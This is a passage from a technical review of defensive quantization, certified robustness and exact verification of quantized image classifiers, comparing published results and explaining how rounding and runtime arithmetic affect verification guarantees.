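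Another experiment suggests that rounding adds little. *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2022) reports quantizing the output of one intermediate stage at a time in adversarially trained Wide ResNets. For the network trained at a radius of 8, this changed accuracy under transferred attacks of radius 2 and 4 by less than a quarter of a percentage point.

The clearer benefit is that rounding no longer does harm. With the penalty, accuracy under attack at 2 bits rises from 8.5% to 50.4%, and clean accuracy at 1 bit rises from 42.0% to 95.8% with β = 0.001. Lin and colleagues explain that a network trained with the penalty has a limited range of values, so fewer activations exceed the ceiling of the number format. In a separate test with 4-bit activations, lowering that ceiling from 6 to 1 reduced an ordinary network's clean accuracy by 0.92 points but did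 not reduce the penalized network's.

A stronger penalty does not always help. For the 4-bit network, accuracy under attack peaked at β = 0.002 and then slowly fell.

### Iterated attacks and adversarial training

The penalty alone gives almost no protection against an iterated attack at a radius of 8. Lin and colleagues tested networks with 1-bit activations and β = 0.002, using ten attack steps of one grey level each. For the transferred attacks, they computed the perturbed images on a separately trained VGG-16. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, and "DQ" marks the networks with defensive quantization.

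| Training | No attack | One-step | Iterated | Iterated, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 39% | 1% | 64% |
| Ordinary + DQ | 95.9% | 53% | 4% | 50% |
| Adversarial, one step from a random start | 91.6% | 52% | 43% | 91% |
| The same + DQ | 94.0% | 63% | 50% | 92% |
| Adversarial, iterated | 86.6% | 46% | 44% | 83% |
| The same + DQ | 87.5% | 53% | 50% | 86% |

Without adversarial training, the method's accuracy is 53% against a one-step gradient attack and 4% against a ten-step one. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 4%, and the figures of roughly 50% in the earlier table mostly show how weak the one-step attack is.

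Combined with adversarial training, the method adds 6 to 7 points of accuracy under the iterated attack and also improves clean accuracy. At a radius of 16, it raises accuracy from 11% to 22% for the network trained on one-step attacks, but adds only 2 points for the one trained on iterated attacks. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, accuracy under the iterated attack at radius 8 rises from 30% to 47%. These are the method's best results, but the experiments don't separate the penalty from the 1-bit rounding, so we can't tell how much of the gain an unquantized network with the same penalty would get.

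Lin and colleagues used the transferred attacks to check for gradient masking, which *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) still lists as a source of false security in heavily quantized networks. Higher accuracy under a direct attack than under a transferred one is a warning sign of masking. They found this pattern in an earlier defence that rounded activations after a tanh function, where accuracy was 71.03% under a direct attack and 61.57% under a transferred one. Their own networks don't show it in the table, which is good evidence that masking does not explain the gains.

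They also conclude that their method consistently improves resistance to transferred attacks, but on CIFAR-10 it does so only for the adversarially trained networks. With ordinary training, it lowers accuracy under the transferred iterated attack from 64% to 50%, and from 42% to 27% at radius 16.

### Attempts to reproduce the results

Song, Fallon and Li later tried defensive quantization and found its results "not as good as expected or reported", though they confirmed that ordinary quantization makes networks more vulnerable. They also found that the penalty takes a lot of computation in deep and wide networks. They left the method out of their comparisons and published no figures for it.

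Farkya, Raghavan and Ziskind (2023), in *Improving the Robustness of Quantized Deep Neural Networks to White-Box Attacks*, report that they could not reproduce the defensive quantization results on other datasets and attacks. They compare their own method only with the 49.8% accuracy that Lin and colleagues published for the 4-bit network under the one-step attack. Neither failure proves that the original figures are wrong, since small differences in training can matter.

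Tao and Wong report numbers for a ResNet-20, a much smaller network, which they trained with both weights and activations rounded to 4 bits and attacked on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8.

| Training | No attack | One-step | 20 steps | 20 steps, transferred | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.5% | 31.1% | 9.1% | 22.8% | 40.5 min |
| Defensive quantization | 84.7% | 45.9% | 24.3% | 29.7% | 46.0 min |
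| Adversarial, 5 steps | 72.1% | 53.4% | 54.5% | 44.0% | 365.4 min |

Here the method more than doubled accuracy under the iterated attack for about 14% more training time. Adversarial training did better against the direct attacks, but it took nine times as long as ordinary training and lowered clean accuracy by 15 points. On MNIST, at the same radius, defensive quantization raised accuracy only from 63.9% to 65.3%, while adversarial training reached 98.9%.

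These comparisons need care because some of the other networks withstood a direct attack better than a transferred one, which is a warning sign of masking. The adversarially trained network did so under the 20-step attack, and Tao and Wong's own method scored about 81% under the direct attack and 47% under the transferred one. Defensive quantization did worse under the direct 20-step attack than under the transferred one, as is normal, so its 24.3% looks more trustworthy, although it is still only an upper limit on robust accuracy. None of the three groups reports testing defensive quantization with AutoAttack or with the rescaled scores that Gupta and Ajanthan used to break binarized networks.

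### Later methods

Song, Fallon and Li focus on the error from rounding the weights. If ΔW is the change in a layer's weights, this error is at most the largest singular value of ΔW times the Euclidean norm of the layer's input. They use this singular value to measure the damage rounding does in each layer. In the layer-wise deviation bound, this singular value limits the new error a layer adds, while defensive quantization limits how much later layers amplify that error.

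On CIFAR-10, the largest value, above 2, was in the last layer of an adversarially trained network. Rounding that network's weights to 3 bits reduced its clean accuracy from 87.27% to 19.84%. The proposed remedy was to retrain an ordinary network on examples chosen to move the decision boundary away from the training samples. After rounding, the retrained network kept 90.14% clean accuracy, compared with 93.77% before, but scored only 5.9% under an iterated attack.

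Song and colleagues then passed the weights of the last few layers through a logarithmic curve to hide the gradient, which they describe as gradient masking. Accuracy under the iterated attack rose to 86.9%, but the Carlini–Wagner attack still reduced it to 23.1%. Under weak one-step attacks, accuracy was 90.8% when the attacks were computed on the network itself and 59.65% when they were transferred from another network. By Lin and colleagues' test, most of this apparent robustness comes from gradient masking.

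Rounding does not always harm adversarially trained networks this badly. Costa and Pinto quantized such networks to 8 and 16 bits after training and found that they kept their greater average distance to the decision boundary. Guesmi and colleagues tested an adversarially trained network under a 20-step attack with a radius of about 8 grey levels. The full-precision network kept 74.53% accuracy, the version with quantization-aware training 68.6%, and the version quantized after training 62.85%. Clean accuracy fell by similar amounts, so these losses may have little to do with the attack.

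*A Layer-wise Adversarial-aware Quantization Optimization for Improving Robustness* (2021), a follow-up to the work on weight errors, describes a method for choosing each layer's quantization settings separately. The method finds the layers with large Lipschitz constants and improves their settings first. The paper reports that this restored the robustness of adversarially trained networks to the full-precision level.

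*Gradient ℓ1 Regularization for Quantization Robustness* (2020) treats rounding as the perturbation. If rounding moves each number by at most δ, the loss changes, to a first approximation, by at most δ times the sum of the absolute values of its gradient. Penalizing that sum during training makes the network less sensitive to rounding at any bit-width, but the penalty isn't designed to defend against adversarial attacks.

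Farkya and colleagues randomly round the input image and the features that feed the classifier. A value can go to any level within a set distance, and more distant levels have less influence. The prediction is a vote across 16 random versions of the network. They also penalize the spacing between levels, because a layer that amplifies noise spreads its values further apart. On CIFAR-10, with a radius of 5 grey levels, the method kept 53.13% accuracy under an iterated attack that averaged over 16 random versions, compared with 7.81% for an ordinary network. Clean accuracy fell from 91.73% to 85.93%. They write that the link between their penalty and the Lipschitz constant of a quantized network needs further research.

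All these defences are designed for an attacker who changes every pixel a little. They don't account for one who changes a few pixels a lot, for example by putting a sticker on an object. Guesmi and colleagues computed such patches on a full-precision ResNet-20 and applied them to another network, ResNet-56. The patches succeeded in 84.17% of cases at full precision and 75.21% at 2 bits. Their defence trains on patches computed for quantized networks while cycling through bit-widths, and lowered the success rate by up to 25% compared with earlier defences.

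### What the penalty would have to guarantee

A certificate based on Lipschitz constants needs a proven bound on how fast the scores can change, and defensive quantization does not provide one. The penalty discourages large singular values but does not rule them out. A singular value of 1.1 adds (1.21 − 1)² ≈ 0.044 to the sum, which raises the loss by only about 0.00002 at β = 0.001. In a chain of 28 layers that can each stretch a perturbation by a factor of 1.1, the perturbation can grow by a factor of about 14.

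Even a penalty of zero would not keep a convolutional layer's Lipschitz constant at or below 1. Take a layer with one input channel, one output channel and a 3-by-3 filter whose nine weights are all 1/3. Rearranged into a matrix, the filter is a single row of length 1, so the penalty is zero. But if an attacker brightens every pixel by 0.01, each output away from the edges changes by 9 × 1/3 × 0.01 = 0.03. The layer's Lipschitz constant is close to 3. *Gradient ℓ1 Regularization for Quantization Robustness* makes a related objection, that weight penalties are well defined only for two-dimensional matrices such as those of fully connected layers.

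The networks also contain batch normalization, which rescales each channel between the convolution and the activation, and the penalty doesn't restrict that scale. A developer could compute the true Lipschitz constant of every layer after training and multiply them, but Lin and colleagues did not report these figures.

A more basic problem is that the argument for the penalty requires every step of the network to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, but rounding is a staircase function, which has no finite Lipschitz constant. For example, 2.999 rounds to 0 and 3.001 rounds to 6 with 1-bit activations and a ceiling of 6. The quantized network can therefore amplify small changes, however well the penalty works on the weights.

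Small layer constants do stop errors from multiplying, although each rounding adds a new one. Rounding to the nearest level can increase the difference between two numbers by at most one step. In the earlier case of ten layers that can each double a difference, the bound on the final deviation is 1,023e if each layer adds a rounding error of at most e. If no layer can stretch a difference, the bound is 10e, a reduction equivalent to almost seven bits of precision. This is the main way defensive quantization could help a certificate survive rounding. The benefit also depends on the margins, which training with the penalty may shrink and which the paper does not report.

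The bound would still be too loose at the bit-widths in the experiments. The first layer of a standard Wide ResNet outputs 16,384 numbers (16 channels of 32 by 32). With 5-bit activations between 0 and 6, rounding can change each number by up to 0.097 and the whole output by a Euclidean distance of up to 12.4. An attack that shifts every pixel of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 grey levels moves the input by only 1.74, if pixel values range from 0 to 1. The worst-case rounding error of this one layer is therefore about seven times the size of the perturbation. At 8 bits it is 1.5, about the size of the perturbation, and every later layer adds its own error. Actual rounding errors partly cancel, but a certificate has to allow for the worst case unless a tighter analysis rules it out.

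More recent training methods enforce a limit on the Lipschitz constant instead of encouraging a small one. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) describes constraining the weights throughout training. On CIFAR-10, a constrained network had about the same clean accuracy as an unconstrained one and lost accuracy more gradually as the attack got stronger.

Ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025), in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, limit the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. The exact constraint is too large to handle, so they replace it with smaller constraints on random projections of each layer. A constraint that holds on a projection may not hold in full, so a developer who wants a certificate would still have to verify the constant after training.

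If L is a proven Lipschitz constant for the real-arithmetic network, each margin can change by at most √2 · L per unit of distance. For L = 1 and the radius of 1.74, a certificate needs a margin above 2.46, plus an allowance for rounding if it must also cover the quantized network. Small layer constants lower both the margin needed for the radius and the rounding allowance, but this helps only if the network's actual margin doesn't shrink with them.

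## Can the quantized network be certified directly?

A developer can also prove robustness directly for the integer computation that the device runs. This proof needs no spare margin for rounding because it already covers every rounding step. It holds for only one number format and one rounding rule, so each quantized version needs its own proof. The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. Exact methods can handle ordinarily trained networks with about a thousand hidden neurons at small radii, and larger networks if they are trained to be easier to verify.

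### What an exact proof costs

Exact methods pass the network's integer operations to a general-purpose solver, as Giacobbe and colleagues did in their MNIST experiment. If the solver proves that no counterexample exists, the sample is robust on every device that uses the same arithmetic.

The first such checks for networks with more than one bit were slow. On that 890-neuron classifier, the median check took 18 minutes at 6 bits and almost 9 hours at 10 bits. On average, the time slightly more than doubled with each added bit.

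Henzinger and colleagues proved that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Verification in real arithmetic is NP-complete, which most computer scientists believe to be easier. But their proof uses numbers whose bit-width grows exponentially with the size of the problem, and it allows properties that combine individual bits of the outputs. Robustness of an 8-bit network involves neither. That problem is still in NP, because a counterexample is a short list of 8-bit numbers that can be checked by running the network once.

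The improved method is also much faster. Using the same underlying solver, the 2020 method decided 92 of 99 MNIST samples at a radius of one grey level, but only 20 of 99 at radius 2 and 1 of 97 at radius 4. The improved method decided 99, 94 and 54 at these radii. The median time fell from 2,798 seconds to 5. This understates the gain because each median covers only the tasks that method finished, and the older method finished mostly easy ones.

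Nearly all of the improvement came from computing a range for each neuron's value before the solver starts. If the range shows that a neuron can never reach the maximum value of its format, for example, the solver doesn't have to consider that case. Without these ranges, the method decided 107 of the 391 tasks instead of 318. The two other simplifications, which shortened the numbers and reused multiplications, added only two or three tasks each.

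### Larger networks and larger radii

Zhang and colleagues replaced the solver for formulas over bits with one for integer linear programming, which optimizes over whole numbers under linear constraints. On a 6-bit network with one hidden layer of 64 neurons, their tool QVIP decided every task up to radius 4 within two hours, while the older tool decided 54.6% of the tasks at radius 4. On the radius-4 tasks that both tools solved, QVIP took about 11 seconds in total, compared with 4,800 seconds for the older tool.

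This comparison also raises doubt about the network size reported in the earlier work. Henzinger's team report two hidden layers, of 64 and 32 neurons, but Zhang's team list only the 64-neuron layer. When Zhang's team reran the older tool on the single-layer network, they reproduced the published success rates almost exactly. On a network with both layers, the older tool decided 42% of the tasks at radius 1 and none at radius 3. The published results therefore probably come from the smaller network. QVIP also performed poorly on the two-layer network, deciding only 24.5% of the tasks at radius 4.

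Unlike the 2020 classifier, QVIP's networks did not become harder to verify with each added bit. On networks with two hidden layers and at a radius of 6, QVIP decided all tasks at 8 and 10 bits, in about a second or less on average, but only two of 50 at 6 bits. The 8- and 10-bit networks were also more robust, so this radius was probably well below the distance at which their samples stop being robust. Proof time seems to depend more on how close the radius is to that distance than on the bit-width.

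The tool accepts radii of up to 30 grey levels, but a large radius does not necessarily make verification hard. On the 6-bit network with 64 hidden neurons, no sample was robust at radius 30, so the solver only had to find a counterexample for each one.

The earlier verifiers assumed simplified number formats. In the widely used PyTorch library, each layer has its own scale, which need not be a power of two, and its own "zero point", the integer that represents 0. *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) models this scheme exactly. Its tool, EQV, first tries to prove robustness from the range of values each neuron can take, then searches for a counterexample with a gradient attack, and passes only the cases still unresolved to an integer solver.

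They tested MNIST networks, quantized with PyTorch's default settings, on 100 test images with a limit of 30 minutes per image. The table shows the percentages of images that EQV proved robust, proved attackable or left undecided. Some entries add up to 98, probably because the network misclassified the other two images.

| Radius (grey levels) | 1 hidden layer of 100 | 2 layers of 100 | 3 layers of 100 | 2 layers of 512 |
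|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96 / 2 / 0 | 95 / 2 / 3 | 93 / 3 / 4 | 88 / 1 / 11 |
| 8 | 89 / 9 / 0 | 79 / 5 / 16 | 45 / 6 / 49 | 16 / 2 / 82 |
| 12 | 62 / 28 / 8 | 36 / 27 / 37 | 12 / 18 / 70 | 1 / 7 / 92 |
| 16 | 33 / 57 / 8 | 7 / 59 / 34 | 0 / 46 / 54 | 0 / 22 / 78 |

The largest of these networks has 1,024 hidden neurons and about 670,000 weights and biases. EQV decided 89% of its samples at radius 4 but only 18% at radius 8. More computation would not help much, since running the solver on 20 parallel threads improved the results by less than 10%, and extending the time limit from 5 to 30 minutes helped EQV only marginally.

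Huang and colleagues also ran QVIP, with a limit of five minutes per task. On a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons, it left 30 of 100 tasks undecided at radius 4, while EQV decided all of them. They warn that the two tools verified networks with different weights and arithmetic. In experiments by Zhang's team, QVIP had decided every radius-4 task for an 8-bit network with the same layout, in 0.26 seconds on average. So a tool's speed on one network does not reliably predict its speed on another, even when their layers are the same size.

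Huang's team then compared the quantized networks with their real-valued originals. The originals resisted attack better at small radii, but the quantized networks did better beyond a certain radius. The measure counts undecided samples as resisting attack, and the quantized networks had more of them, so some of their advantage at large radii may come from counterexamples that EQV did not find in time.

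Verifying the integer network also assumes that its weights don't change in memory. An attacker can turn an 8-bit weight of 85 into −43 by flipping a single bit. In *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) check whether a network keeps its answers throughout an input region after such flips. Their networks have up to 5,120 hidden neurons, five times as many as EQV's largest, but the sizes are not comparable because they round only the weights and biases and run the network in floating point. This avoids the staircase that makes integer networks hard to verify.

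### Pushing intervals through an integer network

Training can make a network much easier to certify. Lechner and colleagues train with quantization-aware interval bound propagation (QA-IBP). Interval bound propagation starts from the range of each pixel and computes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron, layer by layer. QA-IBP computes these bounds with the quantized network's integer operations and trains the weights until the bounds are tight enough to prove robustness.

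For each neuron, the method takes the midpoint μⱼ and half-width rⱼ of every input's range and computes

centre = Σⱼ wⱼμⱼ + b, spread = Σⱼ |wⱼ| rⱼ.

The weighted sum then lies between centre − spread and centre + spread. The integer network multiplies this sum by a scale M, rounds it down and clamps it, so the method does the same to both ends of the range. The new bounds are still valid because rounding down and clamping are monotone, so a larger input never gives a smaller output.

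Suppose a neuron has weights 3 and −2, a bias of 10, a scale of 1/16, and a 4-bit output that can't exceed 15. Its inputs are 100 and 50. Without perturbation, the sum is 300 − 100 + 10 = 210, and the output is 210/16 = 13.125, rounded down to 13. If each input can change by up to 4, the sum can change by up to (3 + 2) × 4 = 20 in either direction.

| Radius | Weighted sum | Scaled and rounded down | Clamped output |
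|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 210 | 13 | 13 |
| 4 | 190 to 230 | 11 to 14 | 11 to 14 |
| 12 | 150 to 270 | 9 to 16 | 9 to 15 |

At the output layer, the sample is robust if the lower bound of the winning score exceeds the upper bound of every other score.

These bounds are exact for a single neuron, but they become loose when neurons depend on the same inputs. Suppose the next layer subtracts one copy of the neuron above from another. The true result is always 0, but at radius 4 the method bounds each copy separately between 11 and 14, so it bounds the difference between −3 and 3. Such errors build up over many layers. According to *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024), interval bounds work reasonably well for networks trained to be robust, but fail to certify ordinarily trained ones.

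Training therefore minimizes a loss computed from the bounds. For each sample, the loss sums the amounts by which the competing classes' upper bounds exceed the correct class's lower bound. The loss is zero once the bounds prove robustness. The straight-through estimator passes the gradient through the rounding, and the training program also rounds the weights and biases on each forward pass. Lechner's team first trained each network normally for 5,000 steps, then gradually raised the radius from 0 to 4 grey levels over 5 million steps on one GPU.

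### A complete verifier on the GPU

The same bounds give a complete verifier for integer networks. It computes the bounds for the whole region around a sample. If they don't prove robustness, it runs a gradient attack within the region. If the attack finds no counterexample, it splits the region in two along the pixel with the widest range and repeats these steps for each half.

In real arithmetic, splitting could go on forever, but an integer network has finitely many inputs, so splitting must eventually reach single images, for which the bounds equal the actual scores. The procedure as written has a small gap because it requires the winning score to be strictly higher than the others. If a single image has a tie that the network resolves in favour of the correct class, the verifier can neither accept the image nor split it further. Running the network once on that image would settle the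 case.

Splitting helps little in practice. With a limit of 20 seconds per sample, the verifier left 3.47% of MNIST samples undecided at radius 4, compared with 3.51% using only the bounds and the attack. On Fashion MNIST it left 18.51% undecided, compared with 19.23%. Each split narrows the range of only one of 784 pixels, so the bounds barely tighten. Lechner and colleagues conclude that most of their gains come from the training.

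But this training made much larger networks verifiable. Their MNIST network has five convolutional layers, which alone contain about 3 million weights (calculated here from the published layer sizes), more than four times as many as EQV's largest network, and the time limit was 20 seconds instead of 30 minutes. Computing the bounds takes only the operations of an ordinary forward pass, so the verifier runs entirely on a GPU, which solver-based methods can't do. Jia and Rinard had already used a similar idea for 1-bit networks, training them so that a logic solver could verify them more efficiently.

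### Certified accuracy and the clamping problem

The table shows certified robust accuracy, the share of samples that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust. The columns with radius 0 show clean accuracy.

| Method | MNIST, radius 0 | Radius 1 | Radius 4 | Fashion MNIST, radius 0 | Radius 1 | Radius 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver, 2020 | 97.1% | 92% | 0% | 85.6% | 44% | 0% |
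| Improved solver | 97.1% | 99% | 53% | 85.6% | 76% | 36% |
| QA-IBP | 99.2% | 98.8% | 95.6% | 86.3% | 80.0% | 59.8% |

The first two rows describe a smaller 6-bit network, and the solvers' low figures at radius 4 are largely due to checks that did not finish. The improved solver's 99% at radius 1 exceeds the network's clean accuracy because Henzinger's team tested only some of the images. QA-IBP's advantage therefore comes from a different network and different training as well as a faster verifier.

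Its figures are also lower limits, because undecided samples may be robust. The true robust accuracy on Fashion MNIST at radius 4 lies between 59.8%, if none of the undecided samples are robust, and 78.3%, if all of them are. On MNIST it lies between 95.6% and 99.1%.

All the QA-IBP networks use 8-bit weights and activations. The weights have six fractional bits, and the activations have five on MNIST and four on the other datasets. Lechner's team didn't vary the bit-width, so there are no certified accuracies at 4 or 6 bits to compare.

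The method worked poorly on CIFAR-10. The result depended on the weight decay, a training setting that pulls the weights towards zero.

| Weight decay | Clean accuracy | Certified, radius 1 | Certified, radius 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 30.0% | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| 0.00005 | 39.6% | 34.1% | 20.6% |
| 0.00001 | 83.1% | 0% | 0% |

Larger networks had high accuracy but no certified robustness on all three datasets, as in the last row. The researchers traced this to clamping. In the example above, at radius 12, the upper bound reaches the ceiling of 15, although the neuron's actual output is only 13. A small change in the weights leaves the upper bound at 15, so its gradient is zero and training can't lower it. Many bounds in a network can get stuck this way while its ordinary activations stay well within the format's range.

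The problem is specific to quantized networks because ordinary ReLU has no upper limit. Widening the quantization range would make the rounding coarser at the same bit-width. Lechner et al. suggest choosing the range based on the bounds instead of the ordinary activations, or using a weight-decay schedule that suits both.

They also proved that robust integer networks exist for any finite set of one-dimensional points at least 2ε apart. Their construction uses five hidden neurons for each grid point within the radius of a sample, so it essentially memorizes the answers. An MNIST image has far too many grid points within its radius for this, and the theorem gives no method for training a practical network.

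### Randomized smoothing with integers

Randomized smoothing takes a vote over the network's predictions on noisy copies of the input and turns that vote into a certified radius. The theorem behind it treats the network as a black box, so it doesn't matter how the network rounds its activations. IntRS (Lin, Lou, Xiong and Shahabi, 2021) adapts this method to devices that use only integer arithmetic.

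In the standard version, the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. If the winning class gets a share p > 1/2 of the votes, the certified radius is σ · Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the radius is about 0.32. An integer-only device can't add real-valued noise, so it needs whole-number noise and a guarantee derived for that noise.

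The device cannot measure p exactly, because it would have to run every possible noisy copy. Instead, it uses a sample of votes to compute a lower bound on p that is correct with a chosen probability. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same class and the developer accepts a 0.1% chance that the bound is wrong, the lower bound is 0.9931 and the radius is about 0.62. With 100,000 unanimous votes the radius is about 0.95, so a hundred times as much computation increases the radius by only about half.

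This guarantee is statistical. At an error rate of 0.1% per image, the expected number of false certificates among 10,000 images is at most ten, whereas a correct exact proof produces none. A developer who certifies the vote but deploys the network without the noise has no guarantee.

Lechner and colleagues point out that IntRS covers only changes bounded in Euclidean distance. Their own certificates limit the change to each pixel, so the two methods cover sets of changes that only partly overlap. On MNIST, a Euclidean radius of 0.62 allows an attacker to change all 784 pixels by about 5 grey levels, or a single pixel by 157. A certificate for 10 grey levels per pixel covers the first change but not the second, and it also covers some changes spread over the whole image that exceed the Euclidean radius.

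Smoothing can handle networks that are far too large for exact methods because it only needs to run them. The certificates for MobileNetV2 on ImageNet, described earlier, use smoothing. For a small integer network with a per-pixel threat, an exact proof or QA-IBP gives a stronger guarantee without thousands of runs per input.

### Comparison with full-precision certified training

QA-IBP's certified accuracy is hard to compare with that of current full-precision methods because the methods are tested at different perturbation radii. QA-IBP reaches 95.6% certified accuracy on MNIST at a per-pixel radius of 4 grey levels, which is a much easier test than the radii of about 25 and 76 commonly used in full-precision studies. On CIFAR-10, full-precision studies commonly use radii of 2 and 8.

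Murray's full-precision networks provide a rough comparison. Their certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 35.95% at a Euclidean radius of 0.141, without an allowance for floating-point rounding. The best QA-IBP network reached 34.1% when each pixel could change by up to one grey level, which permits a Euclidean change of up to 0.22 but excludes larger changes to individual pixels. The figures are similar, but neither set of allowed changes contains the other, and Murray's certifier uses a single conservative Lipschitz constant for the whole network.

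Full-precision training methods have also improved on the loss that QA-IBP uses. According to *Compression Aware Certified Training* (2025), the best results come from combining a loss based on interval bounds with one based on actual attacks. This should help because a loss based only on interval bounds penalizes a network for counterexamples that may not exist. Lechner's team list newer full-precision training methods among the improvements they had not yet tried.

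A single certified accuracy can also hide a large loss of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the QA-IBP network with the best certified accuracy at radius 4 classified only 30.0% of clean images correctly, while another classified 39.6% correctly with a certified accuracy less than 2 points lower. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) uses multi-objective tuning for full-precision training, searching for settings that do well on several measures at once. A fair comparison with quantized networks would require tuning them the same way, with the same radii and architectures, so that only the bit-width differs.

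## What can be claimed about a model that is compressed before deployment?

A developer can claim that a compressed model is robust on a device if the proof describes the arithmetic the device performs, or if a proven bound links that arithmetic to the verified network. Verifying a model and then quantizing it to 8 bits meets neither condition. The verified network usually passes through a converter, an exchange file and a runtime (the software that executes the network) before it runs on a chip, and each of the four can change the function it computes.

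### What the certificate has to specify

Szász and colleagues define a deployed network by its weights and its environment, which covers the number format, the hardware, the software's optimizations and the order of operations. In an integer network, the order of additions doesn't matter as long as no sum overflows. The other details still matter, so a certificate for a deployed quantized network has to specify all of them.

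| Detail | What can go wrong if it is left open |
|---|---|
| Integer weights and biases | Two converters can round the same trained weight differently |
| Scales and zero points | The same integer then stands for a different real number |
| Rounding rule, including ties | 13.5 can become 13 or 14 |
| Width of the running sum | A sum that doesn't fit wraps around or stops at the limit |
| Operator fusion | Merging two layers changes which numbers the converter rounds |
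| Runtime and its version | Another version may use a different routine for the same layer |
| Chip | The routine may use instructions that handle large sums differently |
| Input processing | Resizing or rescaling can enlarge a change before it reaches the network |

Converters often fuse a convolution with the batch normalization after it, because together they form a single linear function. This step is easy to overlook, but it can change the quantized weights. Suppose a weight is 0.30, the normalization multiplies the result by 1.5, and weights are stored in Q4. If the converter rounds the weight first, it stores 5/16, and the combined factor is 0.46875. If it fuses the layers first, it rounds 0.45 to 7/16, or 0.4375. Both are reasonable Q4 versions of the same trained model, but a proof about one does not cover the other.

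### The same layer in TensorFlow Lite and in a verifier

The integer scheme of TensorFlow Lite, which Jacob and colleagues describe, shows how a runtime can depart from a verified model. A neuron adds up its products in a 32-bit integer, then scales the sum down to an 8-bit output. The scale M is a real number, and integer hardware can't multiply by it directly, so the runtime writes M as M₀ · 2^(−n), where M₀ lies between 0.5 and 1 and is stored as a 32-bit fixed-point number. It multiplies the sum by M₀ and rounds to the nearest integer, then shifts the result right by n bits and rounds again.

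Suppose M₀ = 0.7 and n = 5, so that M = 0.021875. The table compares this procedure with a single rounding to nearest and with rounding down, which Lechner and colleagues use in their verifier.

| Sum | Exact scaled value | Rounded down | Rounded to nearest once | Rounded twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 617 | 13.497 | 13 | 13 | 14 |
| 630 | 13.781 | 13 | 14 | 14 |

For the sum 617, the first step gives 431.9, which rounds to 432. Dividing by 32 gives exactly 13.5, which rounds up to 14. If the sums are spread evenly, rounding down and rounding to nearest give different results for about half of them. Rounding once and rounding twice give different results for about one in 64 when n is 5, and less often when n is larger.

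A difference of one step can change a verdict. Suppose the winning class has an exact scaled score of 13.7 and a competing class has 13.497. With a single rounding the scores are 14 and 13, so the winning class still wins. With two roundings both are 14, and the predicted class depends on how the software breaks ties. If it picks the class with the lowest index and the competing class comes first, the input is a counterexample on the device but not in the verified model.

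Whether a verified result holds can also depend on the width of the running sum. The product of an unsigned 8-bit activation and a signed 8-bit weight can be as large as 255 × 127 = 32,385. A 32-bit sum can hold more than 65,000 such products, far more than the 784 inputs of an MNIST network require. A 16-bit sum has a maximum of 32,767, so it can hold only one, since two can reach 64,770. Some processors have a fast instruction that adds products in pairs and clamps each pair to 16 bits, which would reduce this pair to 32,767, about half its true value. A verifier that assumes a 32-bit sum would then be wrong about such a chip, even if it is right about another chip running the same model file. Restricting the weights to the range from −64 to 63 avoids the problem, because the sum of two products then has an absolute value of at most 32,640.

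These differences are easier to handle than floating-point ones because they are deterministic. A verifier can model the device's rounding rule, or a developer can add one output step per layer to the deviation bound to cover all the usual rounding rules. The developer can also test the scaling step exhaustively, because for a fixed M it maps a 32-bit sum to an 8-bit output, which gives only about 4.3 billion cases.

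### The implementation gap

Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, call the difference between the verified network and the one that runs the implementation gap. A developer trains a network f in one framework and converts it to a file f* in ONNX, the exchange format that most verifiers read. The verifier proves a property of f*. Most publications then assume that the property also holds for f, although no translation exists from f* back to f and developers do much of the conversion by hand, without verifying it.

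Even if the conversion is correct, the computation can differ in several ways. An ONNX file does not record the order of additions. The runtime can choose between several algorithms for the same convolution, and researchers have seen this choice vary on GPUs. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, PyTorch and Keras let users fix the choice, but ONNX Runtime does not. Runtimes may also fuse layers, and math libraries round functions such as the exponential differently.

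To show that such effects matter, Cordeiro and colleagues cite accuracy differences of 2.9% between repetitions of the same training run on different platforms and 6% across a whole image-recognition pipeline. Neither figure isolates the effect of inference arithmetic, because the first includes differences that build up over many weight updates and the second includes camera noise and image processing.

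The pipeline figure does point to a related problem, called the embedding gap. A certificate limits changes to the numbers that enter the network, whereas an attacker changes what the camera sees. Software usually crops, resizes and normalizes the image in between. If resizing averages neighbouring pixels, changing each camera pixel by at most one grey level changes each resized pixel by at most one grey level. A sharpening filter can enlarge the change, in which case the certified radius at the network's input corresponds to a smaller radius at the camera.

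Cordeiro and colleagues see two ways to close the implementation gap. One is to verify the program that runs, and the other is to prove that a guarantee for the idealized network extends to its implementation. General software verifiers can in principle do the first, but they scale poorly to neural network code, as the tests by Manino and colleagues showed. Automated testing currently works better in practice but can't prove that an implementation is correct.

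Switching to integers removes some causes of the implementation gap but requires different verifiers. Cordeiro and colleagues compared existing tools and credit QEBVerif and Aster, two tools for quantized networks, with addressing this gap. Neither has a rigorous specification language or produces proofs that a separate program can check. No tool has all five features they looked for, and α,β-CROWN, which won VNN-COMP 2026, has none of them.

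### Which arithmetic a verification query refers to

Verifiers take queries written in VNN-LIB, a language for stating limits on a network's inputs and conditions on its outputs, and read the network from a separate ONNX file. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) explain in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that version 1.0 gave users no way to specify number types, so one solver could interpret a query over real numbers and another could interpret the same query over floating-point numbers. Matthew Daggitt, one of the designers, announced version 2.0 on vnn-list, the field's mailing list, in December 2025.

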